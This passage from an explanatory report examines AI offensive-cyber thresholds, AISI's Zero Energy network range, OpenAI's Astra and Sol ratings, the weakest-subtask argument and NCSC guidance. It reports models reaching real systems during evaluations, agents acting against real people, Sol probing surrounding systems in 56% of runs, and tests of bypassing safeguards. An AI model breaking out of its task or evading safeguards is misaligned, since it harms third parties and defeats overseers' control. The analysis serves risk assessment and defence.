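| AISI publishes the Zero Energy results | 1 December | None (three months after) |

The February rating gave the earliest warning but the least information. GPT-5.6 Sol was still rated High in July, so the rating couldn't show how close OpenAI's models were getting to Critical.

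Sol's results in July were the best warning from a weaker model. It finished most of its runs on The Last Ones and sometimes gained partial control of well-protected software, which suggested that models were getting closer to successfully attacking stronger networks.

The clearest signs came from Astra itself, which by early September had far outscored Sol on long scenarios and recent browser flaws. Anyone who took those results as a warning about networks had about ten weeks before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. But Astra was already on the market with its safeguards on, and the ability already existed, so people could use the scores to anticipate only a test result.

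AISI's chief executive still expected the range to last much longer. Several things may explain this:

- The range took AISI five months. If it finished shortly before the November tests, it started around June, before GPT-5.6 Sol came out.
- Models solved the range the first time AISI used it, so there were no earlier scores to extrapolate from.
- The best evidence that models could do original research came from exploit tests, and using it to predict network attacks meant assuming that a shared ability drives both.
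- AISI was running fewer tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations, after agents in one test had acted against real people. The pause began in August and mostly ended around 1 October, so Astra came out in the middle of it.

AISI had also underestimated progress before. Thesis9 reports that it repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026.

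In both cases, partial results from a weaker model correctly indicated the direction of progress roughly two months ahead, less than half the time AISI needed to build Zero Energy. Partial scores can help an evaluator choose what to test next, but in these cases they were a poor guide to when the next jump would come.

Defenders get more notice of what attackers can do with open-weight models, whose developers can't enforce safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) puts these models four to six months behind the leading models, based on AISI's reporting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027. A company worried mainly about criminals using downloaded models can treat the Zero Energy result as an early warning.

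### Does the weakest subtask limit an attack?

The bottleneck argument holds that an attack can go no better than its weakest necessary part. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding a flaw, a 90% chance of exploiting it, a 90% chance of reaching the database, and a 50% chance of staying undetected. If the attack needs all four and they are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 36\%$$

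Making the first three stages perfect raises the overall success rate only to 50%. On this view, high exploit scores are a poor measure of danger while evasion stays weak, and evaluators should concentrate on the weakest stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly recommends describing specific attackers and stages of attack, then looking for the bottlenecks where AI would help most.

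But the model doesn't have to do everything. If a skilled person takes over evasion and raises its success rate from 50% to 90%, the same attack succeeds 66% of the time, without any improvement in the model. A purchased password or an existing hacking tool can also make up for a weak skill. Attackers can also choose targets where the weakness doesn't matter, such as unmonitored systems when the model is poor at evasion.

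Which argument fits depends on what the attacker already has:

| Attacker | What the attacker lacks | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| A novice relying on one model | Most of the skills | Bottleneck argument |
| Criminals with ready-made tools | Time and staff | The reply, for poorly protected targets |
| An expert team, such as a state agency | Enough new exploits | The reply |
| A model acting without human direction | A person to fill the gaps | Bottleneck argument, unless it can find tools or passwords |

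Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that criminals were combining software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so these attackers didn't need a model that could find zero-days. The software supplied techniques that were already widely available, and AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

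New exploits may be the hardest part of an attack for expert teams to obtain. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will make skilled groups better at finding and exploiting zero-days if they can adapt models or build their own. Such a group can use its own people for evasion and movement, so a model's high exploit score matters even if the model is poor at the other subtasks. OpenAI's first condition is closest to this case, and its second is closest to the case of a novice with an ambitious goal.

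A model acting without human direction has nobody to supply the skills it lacks, but it may not need every skill. In the summer of 2026, models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. How likely a model is to try this is separate from how skilled it is. In OpenAI's simulated tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of runs, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

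Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, and it describes the team that would use the model. OpenAI's cyber conditions specify neither an attacker nor a barrier. A cyber threshold in Anthropic's style would need different versions for a novice and a state agency, because they lack different things.

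### Is threshold testing worth having?

One complaint is that the tests become outdated too quickly. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build benchmarks. Zero Energy then supported this claim.

Developers also largely assess themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the lower warning levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. DeepMind accepts that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. It originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that a single company pausing could leave the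 least careful developers to set the pace. It also concedes that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The most serious objection to thresholds is that they may measure the wrong thing. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying the risk comes from long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. Attacks on old flaws can do great harm without meeting either of OpenAI's Critical conditions.

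The best defence of the threshold is that it led to action before the evidence was complete. In August OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, but it still paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. It later delayed parts of the release. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests to Astra still got through. OpenAI could have taken these steps without a threshold, but the published definition gave outsiders something to check, and AISI's result later supported the rating. GovAI adds that company frameworks have been a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

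The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's design, so it isn't an independent observer, but its response to the result was measured. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in leading models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies reports that the agency also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards.

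The agency gave advice before it had evidence on every subtask. It told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, take unnecessary systems off the internet, and install security updates within hours. It also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, which makes monitoring more valuable while models remain weak at evasion, but someone has to respond in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so an attack could start and finish overnight, before a company that checks its alerts each morning has seen them.
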